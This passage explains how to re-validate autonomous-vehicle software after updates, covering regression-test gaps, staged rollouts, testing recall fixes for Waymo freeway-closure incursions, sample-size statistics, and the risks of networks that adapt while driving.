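| ODD and hazard analysis | Still valid if the car's functions and operating conditions stay the same |
| Labelled test recordings | Reusable, but engineers must score the new version on them |
| Test results for a component | Valid only if neither the component nor its inputs have changed |
| Formal proof about a network | Void if any of the network's parameters have changed, until a verifier repeats it |
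| Threshold of a runtime monitor | Needs checking if the network that supplies its scores has changed |
| Road miles | Partial evidence, as far as the developer can show that the new version is no worse |

Changes in a component's inputs are easy to overlook. An engineer who re-tested only the modified parts of the August release would have re-tested the prediction method and kept the old test results for the feature that avoids blocking buses. A better list of parts to re-test includes every component that uses the changed output, directly or through another component.

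Engineers can then run the old and new versions on the same recordings and compare the outputs they send to the rest of the car's software. Suppose the old prediction network predicts that a school bus will start moving in 2% of the frames where its stop arm is out, and the new one does so in 9%. The new network may have a better average score, but engineers should check how the rest of the car responds in those additional frames.

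### What regression tests miss

A regression test checks that a new version still handles situations that earlier versions handled correctly. Developers usually keep thousands of these tests and run them before each release. The total score can improve even when an update introduces new faults. Suppose the old version fails 500 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 400. If the update fixed 250 of the old failures, then 150 scenarios that used to pass now fail. Engineers should therefore examine each newly failing scenario, even when the total improves.

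The suite may also contain too few examples of the affected situation. If a fault occurs in 1% of school-bus encounters, 50 independent bus scenarios have a 61% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 300 scenarios.

Other gaps come from how engineers build the scenarios. A test that ends once the car has stopped for the bus will miss the car moving off again five seconds later. If a test of one component uses stored outputs from the old prediction network, it will pass whatever the new network does. The Straits Times reports that Waymo's other recall of 19 November followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. A scenario in which the officer stays visible throughout would not reproduce this.

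A staged release, in which only part of the fleet runs the new version at first, can catch some of the faults that tests miss. Suppose a fault would cause four events a week across the whole fleet. If 5% of the cars have the update, they will have one event every five weeks on average, so a two-week trial would probably pass without one. Waymo's first known early departure came on 22 September, a month after the release date and about a week after broad deployment.

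### Testing a fix beyond its incidents

A fix that handles the recorded incidents may work only for them. A more demanding test has several steps:

1. Reproduce the incidents in simulation with the old software. If the old version passes, the simulation lacks whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new version is not evidence of a repair.
2. Keep some incidents from the engineers who write the fix, and use them for the final test.
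3. Vary the conditions around the suspected cause. For a closed lane, this means different cone spacing, missing signs, darkness, and a slow lorry that gives the car a reason to change lanes.
4. Test situations that call for the opposite behaviour. A car that never moves for a priority vehicle may block an ambulance, and one that brakes for every cone may cause a rear-end collision on a freeway.
5. Include remote staff and map updates if the fix relies on them, with realistic delays and some wrong answers.
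6. Before lifting a restriction, drive past enough real closures with a safety driver on board.

The last step takes longer than one might expect. If cars used to enter one in 100 closed zones, then 300 separate closures without an incursion show at 95% confidence only that the new version is no worse. Showing that the rate has fallen to a tenth of its earlier value requires about 3,000. A test team could reach more closures by planning its routes around road works, but it would then have to check that these resemble the closures cars encounter on ordinary trips.

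A period without incidents after a fix is also weak evidence that the fix worked. The incidents in Waymo's second freeway recall begin on 1 October, about 14 weeks after service resumed. Even if there were no incursions before then, the gap could have been due to chance. The first recall report dates incursions to three days in about 27 weeks of freeway service. At that rate, an unrepaired fleet would average 1.6 such days in 14 weeks and have a 21% chance of having none. Before service resumes, the team should decide how many closures the cars must pass without an incursion for the fix to count as a success, because there will be strong pressure to accept a few good months as proof.

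### Models that adapt while driving

Change control assumes that the car runs the version that engineers tested. Some researchers let a network adjust itself to new conditions during the drive, a method called test-time adaptation. After each batch of images, the software changes the network's parameters slightly:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

Updating the network while the car drives can help, as it did for the Boston-trained planner tested on data from Singapore. But a car that makes one update per second changes its network 28,800 times in an eight-hour day, and the test results describe only the network it started with. Each car also drives on different streets, so a fleet of 4,000 soon has 4,000 different networks, and engineers can no longer simply add up the fleet's miles as if one network had driven them all. They also cannot reproduce a failure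 unless the car stored its network's parameters from that moment.

The loss used for adaptation creates a further risk. Nobody labels camera images during the drive, so developers often use a loss that rewards the perception network for being more confident. If fog makes the network mistake a pedestrian for a post, adaptation can reinforce the mistake and raise the confidence that a runtime monitor relies on.

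A developer can limit the adaptation to, for instance, a brightness factor between 0.8 and 1.2, so that engineers can test the detector at many values across that range. Resetting the network before each trip prevents slow drift over weeks, although a long trip through fog can still change it. The car can also score each new version on a few hundred stored images and return to the previous version if the score falls. This check detects whether the network has become worse in familiar conditions, but it provides little information about its performance in new ones.

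If all the parameters can change, engineers have to test the starting network and the update rule together, on long drives with changing conditions. The order of those conditions matters, because an hour of fog followed by an hour of sunshine can produce a different network than sunshine followed by fog. The more cautious alternative is to collect the new data on the road, retrain the network at the company and release it as an ordinary update. The cars then adapt more slowly, but all of them run a version that engineers have tested.
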